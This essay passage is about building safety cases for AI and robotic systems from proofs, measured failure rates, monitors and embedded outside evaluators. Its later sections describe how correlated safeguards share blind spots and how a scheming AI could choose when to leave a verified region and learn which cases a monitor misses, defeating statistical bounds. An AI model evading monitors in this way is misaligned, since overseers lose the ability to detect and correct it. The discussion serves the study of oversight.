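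With this method, nobody has to analyse the whole system at once. The proof about the controller doesn't involve the network's weights. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed the method for this reason, and identified the main challenge as finding suitable assumptions and guarantees.

That challenge is worst when a network takes camera images as input, because nobody can define the set of all images of a hospital corridor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore starts with the rest of the system. The method first checks whether the system would be safe if the network made no mistakes, which exposes faults in the controller. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the system is still safe. Engineers can monitor that assumption while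 the system runs and derive specifications from it for training and testing the network.

### A proof with measured gaps

The robot's guarantee holds only on dry floors. Suppose at most 2% of trips cross a wet floor, and the robot has a camera that looks for water. When the camera detects some, the robot slows to a speed at which it can stop safely even on a wet floor. The camera misses at most 5% of wet floors. In the worst case every miss leads to a collision, so if the sensors work,

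*P(collision) ≤ P(wet) × P(missed, given wet) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.*

That is 0.1% per trip, or at most ten expected collisions in 10,000 trips.

The proof contributes zero for dry floors, so the bound depends only on the two measured numbers. A stricter proof checker would leave the bound at 0.1%, while a mopping policy that halved the number of wet floors would halve it. If the hospital's floors were wet on 10% of trips, the bound would rise to 0.5%, although the proof would still be valid. Sensor faults need a separate term, and if they affect at most 0.05% of trips, the total is at most 0.15%.

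The proof doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an auditor observes 4,000 trips, of which 60 cross wet floors, and the camera detects the water every time. By the usual formulas, the auditor can be 95% confident in each of two limits: at most 2% of trips cross wet floors, and the camera misses at most 5% of those floors. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, and multiplying them shows that the camera misses water on at most 0.1% of trips. But 3,000 trips without a collision would support a 0.1% limit on collisions with 95% confidence and no proof.

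The proof helps more when testers can create the difficult cases. To lower the bound to 0.01%, they could wet the floor 600 times and check that the camera detects it every time, whereas testing the whole robot would take 30,000 ordinary trips. The test floors have to resemble the wet floors the robot will meet. The proof also covers every arrangement of fixed obstacles on a dry floor, including those that never came up on the test trips.

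*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends a similar combination of a learned model and a run-time monitor, and argues that the model cannot reach the required guarantee without the monitor. Its statistical guarantee also accounts for how often the monitor can classify an input with confidence. This matters because a camera that reported water on every trip would never miss a wet floor, but it would always slow the robot down.

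### When multiplying is safe

The multiplication above doesn't assume independence, since the 5% was measured only on wet floors. People often multiply two safeguards' overall miss rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of harmful requests. Both will miss the same request one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in 100 if they miss exactly the same requests, in which case the second safeguard adds nothing.

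Two safeguards built from similar language models may well share blind spots, and an attacker will look for requests that get past both. Developers can account for this by testing the monitor on requests that the filter missed. Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of attacks on its own, so that multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.01%. If the monitor misses 20% of the attacks that got past the filter, the actual combined rate is 0.2%, which is 20 times higher.

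Adding the components' failure rates is safer than assuming that their failures are independent. If the network breaks its contract on at most 1% of trips and the controller breaks its contract on at most 0.1%, then one or both do so on at most 1.1% of trips, however the failures are related. Adding also gives a valid bound for a longer chain, but the bound gets weaker with each component added.

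### What each group can give the others

Red-teamers, who search for ways to make a system fail, can save verifiers a lot of work by supplying counterexamples. Their most useful finding may be a harmful output that satisfies the specification. If a robot proven not to touch anything blocks a fire exit, the proof is still correct, but the specification is missing a requirement. Red-teamers can also find inputs that the proof should cover but doesn't, such as sensor readings from a glass door that reflects no usable echo.

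Interpretability researchers can supply lemmas, which are intermediate claims that shorten a proof. One example is the finding about attention in the networks that return the largest of four numbers. Analyzing a network's weights may also suggest where to look for a hidden trigger. Agarwal lists as an open question how strong a bound one could get by combining interpretability with verification over a bounded domain.

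Once a sound verifier has certified a region, both groups can stop checking the same property there, because more tests could reveal only a mistake in the trusted base. Red-teamers can next attack the regions marked "unknown". Both groups have to describe regions in the same coordinates, since a report that "it fails in bad weather" doesn't give the verifier a region to check.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts such evidence into a single argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For the robot, the main claim could be that collisions happen on at most 0.15% of trips. The proof for dry floors, the two measurements for wet floors and the record of sensor faults would support it. A reader who doubts the figure for wet floors can then see which claims depend on it.

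Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star" for AI, and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an argument of this general type about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined it with access to a private version and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single safety score would have hidden this disagreement.

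An assessment that Apollo Research is carrying out at OpenAI shows how claims can depend on each other. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, Apollo will examine four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
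3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The fourth claim supports the two before it. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable signs, clean test results and clean records of internal use would both be much weaker evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the four claims as independent and multiply their chances of being wrong.

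None of the four claims is a theorem. A verified containment layer could add a fifth claim, that certain actions are impossible even if the other four are false. That claim would depend on its own assumptions, such as that there is no other route to the outside world, and testers would have to look for such a route.

### Proofs that travel

A hospital that buys a certified robot wants to rely on the manufacturer's proof without repeating it. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Those parties need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they are using.

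For a neural network, the obvious way to check is to obtain the weights and run the proof checker. AI companies rarely allow this, because anyone with the weights can copy the model. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could help. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything beyond the fact that it is true. The process might go like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short code that identifies them without revealing them.
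2. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the weights with this hash have a valid certificate for the property φ on the domain D.
3. The buyer checks this second proof, which doesn't contain the weights.
4. Whenever the system runs, special hardware confirms that it is using the weights with the published hash.

The specification and the domain have to stay public, since a secret specification could be one that every system meets. Ammann names zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, which includes hardware of this sort, as starting points, but says that both need further work for this purpose. The trusted base would also have to include the cryptography and the hardware. This method can hide a certificate only if one exists, and there is none yet for the alignment of a large language model, so outsiders need access to examine other evidence.

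### Terms for outside evaluators

On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Its six members work at Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

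In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that depends on it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

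OpenAI's agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026, are narrower. They cover four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

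- Transluce can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning.
- OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.
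- Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and facilities.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models conflicts with the first condition for combining evidence. These are the models Apollo worries about, and outside researchers won't be able to combine Transluce's findings with results about them. The board committee could, if it has the expertise.

Apollo's team of six will have four months. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,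 promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

Who pays for evaluation is another open problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. This conflict of interest affects a machine-checked proof less, since the proof is valid whoever paid for it, but it can affect the choice of specification as much as any other judgement.

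### How to word a claim

One group can't safely reuse another's evidence if it is described loosely. Agarwal gives the example of OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. The statement was accurate for an internal set of test prompts, but it set no bound on the model's behavior on other prompts. Someone who copied the 82% into a safety case as a general property of GPT-4 would be making an untested claim.

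For the robot, a usable claim might read:

*Software version 4.2 never hits a fixed obstacle on a dry floor. We proved this assuming ultrasound readings accurate to 5 cm and a stopping distance of at most 1 m. In 4,000 trips at one hospital, 60 crossed wet floors, and the camera detected all 60. With 90% confidence, at most one trip in 1,000 at this hospital leads to a collision, not counting sensor faults or moving obstacles.*

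This claim is longer than "proven safe", but another hospital could use it. Its managers would know that they have to measure their own floors and that the claim doesn't cover a patient who steps in front of the robot. Evaluators are starting to standardise part of this information. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### A portfolio, or proof above all?

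Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about where to put most of the effort. Hatfield-Dodds doubts the larger promises of guaranteed safe AI and favours a portfolio of methods because the field is so new. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

A supporter of the portfolio would argue from the robot example that improving the proof is pointless while wet floors dominate the risk, and that a mop and a better camera would do more good. Someone who trusts only proof would reply that the example involves no scheming. The robot has no influence over how often the floors are wet, so last year's measurements are a fair guide to next year.

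A highly capable AI might be able to influence the rates that testers measure. Suppose a proof covers some region of inputs, the AI left that region in 2% of tests, and a monitor missed 5% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a bound of 0.1% on undetected departures from the region. If the AI can choose when to leave the region, the 2% no longer applies and the bound rises to 5%. If it can also learn which cases the monitor misses, there is no useful bound left. Adding more safeguards of the same kind may not help, because the AI could look for a case that defeats them all.

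This is a good argument for using proofs, or hard limits on what the system can do, wherever the system could influence a measured number. It is weaker for numbers the system can't affect, such as the rate of random hardware faults. It also doesn't solve the problem of missing specifications. Since nobody can yet prove that a large language model is honest, a developer who accepted only proof would have to confine such models to tasks where honesty doesn't matter, or not use them. Some people would accept that restriction for very capable systems. But companies already use models far more widely, and in those uses most of the evidence comes from tests, monitors and outside evaluators.
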